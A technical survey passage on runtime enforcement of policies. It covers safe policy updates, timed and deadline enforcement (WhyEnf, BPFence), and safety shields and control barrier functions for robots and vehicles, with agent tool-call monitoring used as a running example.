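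A universal update must work after any history the old program could have produced. Engineers can therefore prepare the new program in advance and install it at any moment, even without a record of open obligations. Fewer pairs of specifications allow a universal update because the requirement is stronger.

Both kinds of update have the same worst-case complexity. Checking whether a given new program handles the update correctly is PSPACE-complete in the combined length of the two specifications. Constructing such a program is 2EXPTIME-complete, so the time may grow as an exponential of an exponential. Ordinary synthesis has the same bound, so inheriting obligations does not put the problem in a harder class. The measured increase in time was also small. Building a relay program for two stations took about 16 seconds when the tool ignored old obligations and 17 seconds when the program had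 to work after any history.

Finkbeiner and colleagues tried 21 updates between pairs of specifications taken from robot tasks and a synthesis competition. A universal update existed for 17. For the other four, the update was possible after some histories but not others. One of these four updates extended an arbiter from two clients to three and was possible from 6 of the 11 states in its obligation monitor.

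That arbiter may grant access only to clients that have requested it. The new specification applies only to events after the update, so it does not count earlier requests. The old specification requires a grant for such a request, but the new one forbids that grant as unrequested. The conflict would disappear if the new specification also counted requests from before the update.

The email assistant is in the same position if a new policy forbids all email while it still has to send a confirmation email for a payment. The operator has to cancel that obligation, exempt the confirmation email, or postpone the ban until the assistant has sent the email.

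### Waiting until the change is safe

Dynamic controller update builds postponement of the change into the design. A controller is the program that chooses a system's actions. An algorithm constructs a new controller that also manages the transition, and it guarantees that the system reaches a state in which the change can happen correctly. The conference paper *Assured and correct dynamic update of controllers* and the journal article *Dynamic update of discrete event controllers* (2020) developed the theory.

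*Assured Mission Adaptation of UAVs* (Zudaire, Nahabedian and Uchitel, 2021) summarises this theory and extends it for drone missions. The theory uses four events to separate installing the new controller from changing the policy.

| Event | What happens | What determines the timing |
|---|---|---|
| hotSwap | The new controller takes over | An outside command, which may come at any time |
| reconfig | The system changes its components, such as its sensor software | The new controller |
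| startNew | The new policy applies from this point on | The new controller |
| stopOld | The old policy no longer applies | The new controller |

The old policy must hold until stopOld, and the new policy must hold from startNew onward. After hotSwap, the other three events must all eventually happen. The new controller must have a suitable starting state for every state the old one might be in when the command arrives. It must not rely on blocking events it cannot control, and it must never get stuck.

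Engineers add a transition requirement that restricts the order of these events. A standard choice is

always (the old policy has not stopped, or the new policy has started).

At least one of the two policies is therefore in force at every moment. Since events happen one at a time, startNew has to come before stopOld. For a short time both policies apply, so the system must first reach a situation that satisfies both.

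Suppose the staff close a corridor while the delivery robot is inside it. Under dynamic controller update, the new controller can take over immediately but keep enforcing the old policy while it drives the robot out at a permitted speed. It then starts the new policy and stops the old one.

With some pairs of policies, the robot can never satisfy both at once, for example when the old one confines it to the east wing and the new one confines it to the west wing. The engineers then have to allow a period when neither policy applies and write a separate rule for it, such as a speed limit and a permitted route between the wings.

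A gate can implement only part of this scheme. It can apply the old rules until the robot has left the corridor and the new rules afterward, because this is an ordinary revision rule whose violations happen at definite points. But it cannot make the robot leave, so if the robot's program keeps it in the corridor, the new rules never take effect. A constructed controller is guaranteed to make the change "eventually", but with no time limit, which may not be good enough if the staff closed the corridor because of a gas leak.

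The original theory covered only safety properties. When Zudaire and colleagues added liveness properties, they had to decide what should happen to unfinished tasks. Suppose the old mission requires the drone to deliver every package that becomes available. If this obligation automatically carried over to the new mission, no new mission could cancel a pending delivery. They therefore drop the old liveness obligations by default, but an engineer can keep one by writing it into the transition requirement.

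Live synthesis has the opposite default, and either default can be wrong. The email assistant should normally still confirm a payment it made under the old policy, but a robot carrying a package to a wing that has just closed should normally abandon the delivery. The operator therefore has to specify which open obligations survive a revision, because an algorithm can work out which obligations are open but not what the operator wants done about them.

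Zudaire and colleagues also restrict the missions in a way that makes construction much faster. If the new mission consists of safety rules and tasks that must recur forever, such as visiting two places again and again, construction takes time polynomial in the size of the problem. However, the problem includes a model of all the states the system can be in, which may be very large.

### Replacing the rules in one step

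If the rules change while the monitor is checking a tool call, the monitor may allow a call that both the old and the new rules forbid. Suppose the email assistant's old rules allow transfers of up to 500 euros to supplier A only, and the new rules allow transfers of up to 100 euros to supplier A or B. The assistant requests a transfer of 400 euros to B, which both sets of rules forbid. If the operator installs the new rules after the monitor checks the amount but before it checks the recipient, the amount passes under the old rules, the recipient passes under the new ones, and the transfer goes through.

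To prevent this, the monitor must check each call entirely under the old rules or entirely under the new ones. Carwehl and colleagues do this by putting the change into the same queue as the events the monitor processes. The monitor applies the old rules to events ahead of the change and the new rules to events behind it. This is simple and reliable if all events pass through one queue.

Zheng, Song and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?*, prove correct a protocol for agents that can have several tool calls in progress. These agents can save a checkpoint, split their work into branches, return to an earlier checkpoint and merge branches. In the paper's example, an agent buying one laptop for a school saves a checkpoint, obtains approval for the purchase and authorises a payment to one supplier. It then returns to the checkpoint to consider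 another supplier. The restored workspace shows neither the approval nor the payment, so an agent that relied on it might pay for a second laptop.

A trusted runtime, the software that executes the agent's tool calls, keeps a record that the agent cannot alter. When the agent asks to restore or merge, the runtime uses the record to calculate which calls it may permit next. It checks the record again immediately before installing the new rules, because another call may have changed it. If the record has changed, the runtime recalculates. Otherwise, it replaces all the affected rules in a single indivisible step. If the machine crashes during the replacement, either all the new rules or none are in force after a restart.

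The second check is needed even if the agent has obtained no new permission in the meantime. A restored branch may repeat its request for the school's approval, and the runtime reuses the approval it already has. The list of authorisations stays the same, but the branch has moved past the approval step, so a merge that was safe before may now be unsafe.

The record must also link each call to the action it refers to. Zheng and colleagues prove that two records can contain the same calls, actions and authorisations but require opposite answers because those items are linked differently. Without the links, the runtime cannot determine whether "approve purchase 42" repeats an old request or makes a new one.

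Their rule for unfinished work is stricter than the defaults in live synthesis and dynamic controller update. Any result the task required before the change remains required unless the record shows that it is complete or the authority that required it has cancelled it. The agent cannot drop an obligation by leaving it out of its request.

This can make a change impossible even when each obligation could be met alone. Suppose a software team must keep two procedures available. In a normal release, approval comes before deployment. In an emergency, the team deploys first and then files a report. If the workflow allows deployment before approval, a normal release can no longer get its approval in time, but if it blocks deployment until there is approval, the team can't use the emergency procedure. The checker rejects a workflow meant to keep both procedures available and produces a proof that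 no set of rules would work.

The protocol requires that every tool call pass through the runtime and that the runtime have a finite list of the relevant calls before it evaluates a change. Zheng and colleagues verified the checker and the main safety argument in Lean, and ran nineteen tests of an implementation. In the changes they analyse most fully, the school's purchasing policy stays the same while the agent's plan changes. Revising the policy itself requires the same indivisible replacement, which must include converting the monitor's stored state. If the monitor copied the day's payment totals and then authorised another transfer before the new rules took effect, the copied totals would be too low.

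Whether a call falls before or after the change depends on when the runtime authorises it, which may be before the call takes effect. If the runtime authorises a transfer of 400 euros at 11:59 and the cap falls to 300 at noon, the request may still be in the queue and reach the bank at 12:01. The switch was atomic, and the transfer complied with the rules in force when the runtime authorised it. To stop such a transfer when lowering the cap, an operator must also cancel the queued requests.

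## Proofs about deadlines and clocks

A monitor that can only stop a program cannot enforce "reply to every customer within five seconds", because time keeps passing after the program stops. A monitor that can send the reply itself can enforce this policy. A monitor that can only delay actions can hold back one that comes too early, but it cannot correct one that comes too late.

### Why a gate cannot enforce a deadline

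Suppose the email assistant must reply to each customer's message within five seconds, and a clock sends the monitor one tick per second. A history breaks the rule if more than five ticks follow a message before the assistant replies to it. This rule is a safety property, like Schneider's limit on waiting for a resource.

Basin and colleagues use a rule of this form, with a limit of three time units, to illustrate their condition that every violation must end in a controllable event. Their argument also applies to a limit of five seconds. A message followed by five ticks still complies, because the assistant could reply before the next tick, so a transparent gate must allow it. If a sixth tick comes next, it completes a bad prefix, and the gate cannot prevent the tick.

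Stopping the assistant early doesn't help. A gate that ended the run after four ticks would cut off an assistant that was about to reply in time, and the customer would still get no reply.

Now suppose the monitor can also send a reply itself. It waits five ticks and, if the assistant has not replied by then, sends the reply before the sixth. Every run then complies, and the monitor never interferes with an assistant that replies in time. But the monitor must be able to act without being triggered by an event from the assistant, because a frozen assistant produces no events.

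Whether a monitor can send the reply depends on what counts as a reply under the rule. Khoury and Hallé classify actions by whether a monitor can insert them, suppress them, both or neither, and they list sending an email as an action that a monitor can suppress but not insert. This is reasonable for an email that answers the customer's question, since the monitor doesn't have the answer. But a monitor could easily send "we have received your message" from a template. A rule that requires an acknowledgement within five seconds can therefore be enforceable even though a rule that requires an answer is not.

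Khoury and Hallé use a delay as their example of an action that a monitor can insert but not suppress. The monitor can make a request wait longer, but it cannot undo a wait that has already happened.

### Timed automata

Most proofs about timing rules use timed automata, which Rajeev Alur and David Dill introduced in 1994. A timed automaton is a finite state machine with a fixed number of real-valued clocks that all advance at the same rate. A transition can reset clocks to zero. It can also have a guard, a comparison of clocks with whole numbers that must hold for the transition to occur. The five-second rule needs two states and one clock, if one reply may answer all earlier messages. A message moves the automaton from "idle" to "waiting" and resets the clock. A reply moves it back only if the clock is at most 5. An algorithm can decide whether a timed automaton can ever reach a given state,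 and this problem is PSPACE-complete.

Hybrid automata extend the model with quantities that change at different rates from clocks, such as the distance to an obstacle. *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (2026) uses them for an enforcer that can act at any instant, whereas an earlier framework could edit events only at clock ticks. In one example, the enforcer holds back an action at time 1 and releases it at time 1.29, between two ticks.

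### Delaying and suppressing events against a clock

Srinivas Pinisetty, Yliès Falcone and colleagues began studying enforcement for timed automata in 2012. Their monitors store events and release them later, in the same order, at times that satisfy the policy. The first version could only delay events, but later versions can also suppress an event if no delay would make it comply.

Suppose a bank requires at least 10 seconds between transfers and closes each session after 30 seconds. The timed automaton for this policy has one clock for the time since the session opened and another for the time since the last transfer. The guard on each transfer requires the session clock to be at most 30 and, after the first transfer, the other clock to be at least 10. The assistant requests four transfers, and the monitor releases each one as early as it can.

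| Transfer | Requested at | Earliest time the 10-second gap allows | What the monitor does |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 s | 2 s | Releases it at 2 s |
| B | 5 s | 12 s | Holds it for 7 s and releases it at 12 s |
| C | 14 s | 22 s | Holds it for 8 s and releases it at 22 s |
| D | 23 s | 32 s | Suppresses it, because the session closes at 30 s |

A gate would have to decide on each transfer immediately. It would allow A, block B, allow C at 14 seconds and block D, which comes only 9 seconds after C. The delaying monitor lets one more transfer through than the gate. If the assistant leaves 10 seconds between its transfers, the monitor releases them all without delay.

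Rescuing B also has a drawback, because the monitor could have released C at 14 seconds and D at 24 if it had suppressed B. When B arrived, the monitor could not predict that D would follow or determine whether B or D mattered more to the user.

### When waiting uses up the deadline

The bank's rule is easy to enforce with delays because the monitor can check each transfer against past events and the clock. Some rules also depend on what the assistant does next. An edit automaton can enforce "every payment is eventually confirmed" by holding each payment until the confirmation arrives, but this may fail if the payment has its own deadline.

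Suppose a rule requires a payment within 5 seconds of a supplier's invoice and a confirmation at some point after the payment. An invoice arrives at time 0, and the assistant requests the payment at 2 seconds and the confirmation at 9 seconds. This run complies with the rule. But the monitor has to release or suppress the payment by 5 seconds, before it can determine whether a confirmation will follow. If it releases the payment and the assistant crashes before requesting the confirmation, the output violates the rule. If it suppresses the payment, it changes a compliant run.

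If the assistant requested the confirmation at 4 seconds, the monitor could release both events at once. The payment would go out 2 seconds late but within its deadline. Holding an event back therefore works only if the information the monitor needs always arrives before the event's deadline.

Neykova, Bocchi and Yoshida (2014), in *Timed Runtime Monitoring for Multiparty Conversations*, built a monitor with the same asymmetry between early and late events. In their example, a master program has a worker count the occurrences of a word in a set of log files, and the worker must reply after exactly 20 seconds. If the worker sends its reply after 15 seconds, the monitor holds the message for another 5. If 20 seconds pass without a reply, the monitor can only raise a timeout error, which the program may handle in its own way. The worker avoids this by interrupting its search at 20 seconds and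 sending a partial count.

Some timing rules conflict from the start. In another example from Neykova and colleagues, one program may send a message at any time before 10 seconds, but the recipient must receive it before 5 seconds. If the sender waits until 8 seconds, it obeys its own rule but makes it impossible for the recipient to obey the other. Neykova and colleagues check for such conflicts before anything runs. An operator who shortens a deadline during a run could introduce the same kind of conflict, so revised deadlines need this check too.

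Real clocks also make the enforced rule less exact than the written one. Neykova and colleagues let their monitor ignore small discrepancies, because even simple operations take time. For example, it accepts a clock value of about 18.35 seconds where the rule requires exactly 18. This was harmless in the cases they studied, but a proof about the exact rule does not cover a monitor with this tolerance.

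### Causable and suppressable events

To guarantee that something happens by a deadline, a monitor must be able to make it happen. *Real-Time Policy Enforcement with Metric First-Order Temporal Logic* (2022) studied monitors that can cause some actions and suppress others, but only in response to events. Hublet, Lima and colleagues added the ability to act without an event in *Proactive Real-Time First-Order Enforcement*. Their tool is WhyEnf.

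Each kind of event is labeled as causable, suppressable or only observable. The main example is a system that stores personal data under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law. The enforcer can cause the deletion of data and suppress its use, but it can only observe a user's consent or request for deletion.

These labels depend on how engineers built the system. Hublet, Kvamme and Krstić (2024), in *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification*, point out that data use becomes suppressable if the system always checks with the enforcer before processing anything. Deletion becomes causable if the system gives the enforcer an interface for erasing particular items. If that interface doesn't reach the backups, the enforcer may record a deletion while a copy survives.

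Hublet and colleagues write policies in metric first-order temporal logic. Unlike the logic of the registry's 30-day rule, it can also refer to the future and to particular users and data items. One of the rules says that the system may use a person's data only after that person has consented or someone has claimed another legal ground. The enforcer needs only the past to judge this rule, and it suppresses any use that breaks it. Another rule implements the right to erasure:

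always, for every user and data item: if the user requests deletion of the item, then *within 30 days* the system deletes it.

The enforcer cannot satisfy this rule by suppressing the use of data, because the rule requires a deletion and the system may do nothing. The enforcer has to cause the deletion.

Typing rules, applied from the smallest parts of a formula upward, determine whether a policy belongs to a class that the enforcer can handle. "If A, then B" qualifies if the enforcer can suppress A or cause B. The deletion rule qualifies because the enforcer can cause the deletion, even though it cannot prevent the request. If the enforcer must make something happen "eventually", the formula must give a finite time limit. If the law said only "delete the data eventually", the rule would fall outside the class because there would be no last moment at which to act. An operator could still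 choose a limit and enforce the stricter rule.

The typing rules also prevent policies from requiring the enforcer to cause infinitely many events, such as sending a notice to every possible email address. Notifying every address that has sent a message takes only finitely many events, because the enforcer can find those addresses in the history.

Hublet and colleagues prove that their enforcer is sound for every policy in the class and transparent for a smaller class. No algorithm can decide enforceability for every formula in the logic, so the typing rules must reject some policies that another enforcer could handle.

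A new rule may also require something the enforcer cannot do. Suppose a company must keep certain records until a lawsuit ends, and an operator might add the rule "delete nothing that the court has asked for". Deletion in this example is causable but not suppressable, so the enforcer cannot stop the system from deleting a record on its own. The operator can at least exempt those records from the erasure rule so that the enforcer itself does not delete them.

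### Acting at the last possible moment

The enforcer waits to delete the data until just before the clock tick that would complete a violation. Deleting it as soon as the user asks would be sound but not transparent, because the system might have deleted the data itself on day 20, as the rule permits. Hublet and colleagues take the idea of waiting from work by Basin, Debois and Hildebrandt, who called it acting "in the nick of time".

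In the GDPR example, time advances in days. The enforcer stores each unmet obligation with the time that remains and updates that time each day. If Alice asks on day 10 for her date of birth to be deleted and the system doesn't respond, the deletion remains stored as an unmet obligation while its remaining time decreases.

| Time | Event | Obligation the enforcer stores | Enforcer's command |
|---|---|---|---|
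| Day 10 | Alice requests deletion | Delete within 30 days | None |
| Day 25 | The system uses another person's data | Delete within 15 days | None |
| Day 40 | The system uses another person's data | Delete within 0 days | None |
| Day 40, just before the clock moves to day 41 | None | Delete within 0 days | Delete Alice's date of birth |

The enforcer does nothing when an event arrives on day 40, because the system could still delete the data later that day. It acts only when the remaining time is zero and the clock is about to advance. If the system had deleted the data on day 25, the enforcer would have removed the obligation and never intervened.

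Waiting also leaves time to revise the policy. If the court asks for Alice's record on day 35, the operator can exempt it from the erasure rule before the enforcer deletes it. But if the operator shortens the deadline, some requests may already be overdue, as in the registry. The operator can avoid this by setting the new deadline to "15 days after the request or one day after the change, whichever is later".

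An enforcer that acts at the last moment has no time to try again if its command fails. If the database is offline at the end of day 40, the command fails and the system violates the policy. The operator could have the enforcer act on day 38 instead, leaving two days to retry. But the enforcer would then also intervene in some runs where the system would have deleted the data on day 39 or 40, so it would no longer be transparent.

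### How fast the enforcer must be

The soundness proof assumes that the enforcer sees events in the order in which they happen and can finish its work between two ticks. Hublet and colleagues state the timing requirement as

*t* > *s* + 2*c* + *e*,

where *t* is the time between ticks, *s* is the longest time the system needs to report its events and carry out the enforcer's commands, *c* is the longest time a message takes between the two, and *e* is the longest time the enforcer needs to decide. For example, if *s* is 300 milliseconds, *c* is 50 and *e* is 200, the total is 600 milliseconds. Ticks one second apart would be slow enough, but ticks half a second apart would not.

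Even a day between ticks may be too short, because many obligations may fall due at once. If a data breach leads 50,000 people to request deletion on the same day and the system does nothing, the enforcer will have to order 50,000 deletions just before the same tick 30 days later. *s* has to include the time for all of them.

Hublet and colleagues tested WhyEnf on GDPR policies and reported that it enforced all of them in real time with modest overhead. Hublet, Lima and colleagues later presented a tool called EnfGuard in *Scaling Up Proactive Enforcement*. On six benchmarks with real and synthetic policies and logs, it handled peak rates of 1,000 to 10,000 events per second and ran up to 30 times faster than earlier work. EnfGuard also supports sums and counts, which the email assistant's payment cap needs.

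At those rates, the enforcer spends an average of between 0.1 and 1 millisecond on each event, which is fast enough for most office software. But whether it meets its deadlines depends on the slowest case, which an average does not show. An enforcer that usually decides in a millisecond but occasionally pauses for two seconds would miss some one-second deadlines.

### A deadline rule inside the Linux kernel

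*Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* (Galletta, 2026) describes BPFence, a monitor that runs inside the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. BPFence uses eBPF, which lets users run small, checked programs in the kernel when particular events occur. Programs attached to LSM hooks run before a sensitive operation and can block it, while those attached to other points can only report an operation after it has happened.

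BPFence can express the rule "when A happens, B must happen within a given time". One of Galletta's examples requires a program to close every file within five seconds of opening it. BPFence can raise an alert when a program breaks this rule, but it cannot enforce it. It can block both the opening and the closing of a file, but blocking either doesn't help if the program leaves the file open. A type system identifies this problem before the policy runs by classifying each policy according to whether a violation can come from an event the kernel can block, an event it can only observe, or a missed deadline. An operator can choose to block an operation or kill a process only if every violation of the policy ends with an event the kernel can block.

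One deadline rule limits how BPFence can respond to violations of any rule in the same policy. BPFence can kill a process that reads a private login key, connects to another computer and then tries to run a command. But if the operator adds the file-closing rule to that policy, the type system allows only alerts for the whole policy. To keep the stronger response, the operator has to put the two rules in separate policies.

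An eBPF program runs only when an event reaches it, so it may not detect that a five-second deadline has passed. BPFence therefore has a separate process that periodically checks for expired deadlines. An alert can be late by up to the time between checks.

BPFence stores deadlines in a fixed-size table and discards the least recently used entry when the table is full, so it can lose an obligation that is still open. Galletta's pseudocode also has only one entry for each combination of process and deadline rule. If the implementation works the same way, opening a second file before closing the first would overwrite the first file's deadline.

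A monitor could enforce the file-closing rule if it had a timer that let it act before the deadline. Linux closes a process's files when the process ends, so the monitor could kill the process just before the five seconds run out. This would make closing a file causable in Hublet and colleagues' terms, although killing a whole process to close one file is drastic.

Galletta measured the overhead of monitoring on a laptop, using a test program that repeatedly opened and closed files. Without a monitor, each operation took 1,318 nanoseconds.

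| What the monitor checks | Added time per operation | Overhead |
|---|---|---|
| A process outside the policy's scope | 61 ns | 4.6% |
| One rule that forbids an operation | 240 ns | 18.2% |
| Twenty such rules | 295 ns | 22.4% |
| Ten conditions on the process's history | 432 ns | 32.8% |

About 70 percent of the 240 nanoseconds was spent working out the file's full path, so adding more rules adds little delay. On nginx, a widely used web server, a policy with two sets of history rules reduced requests served per second by 5.5 percent. None of these policies contained a deadline, so the figures measure the overhead of remembering past events in the kernel but not of tracking open deadlines.

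Galletta also tested seven policies, each with one program that imitated an attack and one that behaved legitimately. One policy raised an alert when a file stayed open for more than 30 seconds. BPFence blocked or reported all seven attacks and none of the legitimate programs. With so few programs, the tests show that the monitor works as designed but give little evidence of how often it would raise false alarms in normal use.

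An operator can replace a BPFence policy while the monitored programs keep running. BPFence loads the new monitor and gives it the list of processes to watch before detaching the old one, so no process goes unmonitored. For a deadline rule, the open deadlines must also be transferred to the new monitor.

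## Proofs about machines that keep moving

A robot keeps moving after a gate blocks a motor command, as do the people and vehicles around it, whereas blocking an email leaves the outside world unchanged. A robot's monitor therefore has to act while a violation is still avoidable, which may be seconds before the violation would happen, and supply a command to replace the one it blocks.

### Why blocking comes too late

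*Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) explains why older monitors don't suit a system that must respond to its surroundings at every step. A monitor for such a system cannot halt it, as Schneider's does, or hold back its outputs, as an edit automaton does. It can only replace a bad output with a better one in the same step. Bloem and colleagues had hardware circuits in mind, but a motor also needs a command at every step.

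Replacing the last bad command may not be enough to prevent a violation. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to slow down long before it reaches the edge. A robot travelling at 2 m/s that can brake at 1 m/s² needs 2 metres to stop. If it is 1.9 metres from a staircase it is heading towards, it hasn't broken any rule yet, but no command can keep it off the stairs.

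The safe set contains the physical states from which some available control keeps the system compliant from then on. A state includes speed as well as position, so the same spot near the stairs can be safe at 1 metre per second and unsafe at 2.

The rule "Stay off the stairs" fails Basin and colleagues' test because a violation ends in a position reading, which a monitor can't block. The stricter rule "Give no command that could take the robot out of the safe set" passes because every violation ends in a command. A monitor can enforce it if the robot starts inside the safe set.

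Under the stricter rule, the delivery robot must slow to 0.5 metres per second by the time it is two metres from any doorway, in case someone steps out. With the same brakes, slowing from 1.5 metres per second takes one metre, so the robot must start braking at least three metres from the door, and earlier if people may walk toward it. Most of the time nobody will step out, and the monitor will have slowed the robot unnecessarily.

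### Shields as winning strategies

A shield is a monitor that engineers compute from a model of the environment. Alshiekh and colleagues treat the problem as a game in which the environment tries to force a violation and the system tries to avoid one. The construction has five steps:

1. Write the safety rule as a finite automaton.
2. Write a second automaton, the abstraction, that describes roughly what the environment can do.
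3. Combine the two into a game. In each round the environment chooses an observation and the system then chooses an action.
4. Start with all the states that comply. Remove each state in which the environment has a move that leaves the system no action leading to a remaining state. Repeat until there is nothing more to remove.
5. During the run, allow the actions that lead to a remaining state and replace all others.

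The states left after step 4 form the winning region, which is the safe set according to the model.

One example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, and users draw off up to 1 litre per second. To limit wear, the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. The calculation works backward from an overflow.

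| Time the valve must still stay open | Levels removed | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 98 litres or more | Two more litres would fill the tank |
| 2 seconds | 96 litres or more | The tank could hold 98 litres with one second left |
| 3 seconds, because the valve is about to open | 94 litres or more | The tank could hold 96 litres with two seconds left |

The shield therefore prevents the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres. It also keeps the valve open until the tank holds at least 4 litres, because once the valve closes, the tank could lose 3 litres before the valve may open again. The full game has 602 states.

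The shield forbids opening the valve at 95 litres even when someone is running a bath and opening it may do no harm, because the model does not guarantee that anyone is drawing water. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield interferes as little as possible given the model. For every action it blocks, some environment that fits the model could cause a violation whatever the system did next. Engineers who want fewer interventions therefore need a more exact model.

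The guarantee also depends on the model being right. If the pipe can deliver 3 litres per second, opening the valve at 93 litres may bring the level to 102. Any behaviour outside the model counts as a win for the system in the game, so the proof doesn't cover this overflow.

When several replacement actions are safe, the shield needs a rule for choosing one. In one version, the controller ranks its actions and the shield takes the highest-ranked safe one. Bloem and colleagues instead limit how long the shield may deviate from the controller's output. Their example is a traffic light where a highway crosses a farm road. The lights must never both be green, and both must be red before the green changes from one road to the other. Suppose the farm road has green and a faulty controller turns both lights green. The shield could keep only the farm road green or turn both lights red. Either could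 be the correct output, so the shield tracks both possibilities and uses later outputs to decide between them. It may deviate for at most *k* steps after an error. If a second error occurs during that time, the shield drops the limit and enforces only the safety rules.

### Control barrier functions

Speed and distance vary continuously, and dividing them into small steps can make the game very large. A control barrier function works directly with the equations of motion. Engineers choose a function *h* of the state that is positive inside a safe region, zero on its edge and negative outside. In the simplest form, the monitor then permits only commands that satisfy

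d*h*/d*t* ≥ −γ*h*,

where γ is a positive constant. If the equations of motion are d*x*/d*t* = *f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*)*u*, where *x* is the state and *u* the command, the inequality becomes

∇*h*(*x*) · (*f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*)*u*) ≥ −γ*h*(*x*).

*h* can fall quickly far from the edge, only slowly near the edge, and not at all on it. Therefore *h* at time *t* is at least its starting value times e^(−γ*t*), so it never becomes negative and the system never leaves the region. The function qualifies as a control barrier function only if, at every state in the region, some available command satisfies the inequality.

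For a robot at distance *d* from a line, with speed *v* and maximum braking *b*, a suitable function is

*h* = *d* − *v*²/(2*b*),

the distance left over after an emergency stop. The inequality then limits the acceleration *a* to at most *b*(γ*h*/*v* − 1). The table assumes a speed of 1.5 metres per second, brakes of 1 m/s² and γ = 0.5 per second.

| Distance to the line | Distance left after an emergency stop | Highest permitted acceleration |
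|---|---|---|
| 4.125 m | 3 m | 0 (the robot may keep its speed) |
| 2.625 m | 1.5 m | −0.5 m/s² (half braking) |
| 1.125 m | 0 m | −1 m/s² (full braking) |

If the controller asks to speed up at 2.625 metres, the monitor orders half braking, the permitted command closest to the request. The monitor finds this command at each step by solving a quadratic program, a standard kind of optimisation problem. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) uses such a program to combine the safety condition with a goal for the controller. It also gives conditions under which the commands change smoothly enough for the equations of motion to have a well-defined solution.

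The second row also shows that this monitor intervenes earlier than it has to. The robot could keep its speed for another second and still stop at the line. A larger γ delays the braking but makes it more abrupt.

The simpler choice *h* = *d* doesn't work when the monitor controls the brakes. The rate of change of distance depends on the current speed, so the acceleration does not appear in the inequality. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) extends the theory to such constraints and to limited actuators, and *Survey Paper on Control Barrier Functions* (2024) covers the high-order functions used when the command is missing from the inequality. Actuator limits matter here because a wet floor might halve the robot's braking. On the edge of the old region, the inequality would still require braking at 1 m/s², which the robot could no longer achieve. The engineers would need a new *h* based on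 a stopping distance of 2.25 metres instead of 1.125.

### Switching to a trusted controller

Lui Sha described the Simplex design in 2001. *CIPS* (Malik, 2026), a preprint about how often machines must recheck their state, describes it as a complex, unverified controller with a thoroughly verified, conservative one as its fallback. A switch chooses between them without judging each command separately. At each check, it determines whether the fallback could still keep the system safe if the complex controller stayed in control until the next check. If not, the fallback takes over.

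Suppose the fallback can only brake in a straight line. A robot moving at a steady 2 metres per second needs 2 metres to stop, and the switch checks it ten times a second. At 2.15 metres from an obstacle the robot could still stop in time, but by the next check it will be 1.95 metres away, so the switch has to act now.

Engineers have to verify only the fallback and the switch, which helps meet Anderson's requirement that a security mechanism be small enough to analyse completely. But the system can then use only part of its safe set. A robot that could still steer around the obstacle is treated as unsafe once this fallback can no longer stop it in time. The fallback also has to keep the system safe indefinitely. A drone cannot switch off its motors in the air, and one that hovers will eventually run out of battery, so its fallback has to include a landing.

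### Why sampling and latency shrink the safe set

The barrier inequality assumes that the monitor acts continuously, but real monitors check at intervals and their commands take time to arrive. Malik allows for the intervals by shrinking the permitted region. If a quantity can change by at most *L* per second and the monitor checks every Δ*t* seconds, the monitor may treat a value as safe only if every value within *L*Δ*t* of it is also permitted.

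In Malik's example, one car follows another and must stay at least 3 metres behind it. The gap can close at up to 8.5 metres per second. The follower checks the gap every 0.30 seconds, and the radio message that triggers a response takes 0.10 seconds to arrive.

| Component | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum gap | Given | 3.00 m |
| Movement between checks | 8.5 × 0.30 | 2.55 m |
| Movement while the message travels | 8.5 × 0.10 | 0.85 m |
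| Gap at which the monitor must respond | Sum | 6.40 m |

Malik's own boundary is 5.55 metres, which leaves out the last margin. In the theorem, the message starts 0.10 seconds early to make up for this, but that requires forecasting when the gap will reach the boundary. In the benchmark, the message goes out when the gap reaches 5.55 metres. If the gap is 5.56 metres at one check, it could be 3.01 metres at the next and 2.16 metres when the message arrives. This worst case didn't occur in the simulation, where the gap never fell below 4.41 metres. The method needed 15 messages in 100 seconds, compared with 2,127 on a fixed schedule.

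Even the 6.40-metre figure leaves out momentum, because Malik assumes that the response restores a safe state as soon as it takes effect. A real car keeps closing the gap while it brakes. If the car ahead keeps a steady speed and the follower is closing at 8.5 metres per second when it starts braking at 6 m/s², the gap shrinks by about another 6 metres.

Uncertainty about position uses up a margin in the same way. Malik also simulates a drone that must stay within 1.5 metres of its planned path but works out its exact position only occasionally. Between these checks, its possible error grows to 1.5 metres in about 2.5 seconds. Finding its position takes 0.35 seconds, so it must start within about 2.1 seconds. In the simulation the drone reached the limit exactly, so slightly more drift than the model assumes would have carried it past.

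### Shields for delayed observations

An observation may already be out of date when it reaches the shield, while commands the shield has approved are still taking effect. In *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation*, Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues (2023) include these delays in the game. Their shield uses an earlier state and the actions sent since then to compute every state the system could be in now, whatever the environment has done in the meantime. It permits only actions that are safe in all of those states.

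Solving this game directly would require a separate state for every possible queue of actions, and the number of queues grows exponentially with the delay. The algorithm instead solves the game without delay, then with a delay of one step, then two, and so on. If the system cannot guarantee safety starting from a given state with a short delay, it cannot do so with a longer one, so the algorithm can discard that state before the next round.

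Cano Córdoba and colleagues tested the shields in CARLA, a driving simulator, using half-second time steps. In one scenario, a car approaches a crosswalk and a pedestrian can move one metre per step. With a delay of three steps, the pedestrian may be up to three metres from the last reported position, so the car has to brake earlier. In another scenario, two cars approach an intersection with no traffic lights. The shield braked, released the brakes when the other car behaved better than the worst case, and then braked again.

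None of the cars broke the safety rules in these tests. In the pedestrian scenario, however, the shield occasionally reached a state in which no action was safe according to its model, because the model divided continuous motion into steps. The shield's guarantee did not apply in those states.

The shield also needs a way to choose among safe actions when it doesn't know the current state. It can prefer actions that lead, on average, to states many steps away from danger, or to states that can tolerate a long delay. The two measures can differ greatly. Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, describes a game in which one state is a fixed number of steps from danger but can tolerate an arbitrarily long delay. Similarly, a robot parked next to a forbidden area is one command away from entering it, but old observations do no harm while it stays parked. In the experiments, both measures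 led to almost the same number of interventions, and the distance to danger took less computation.

### Acting between samples

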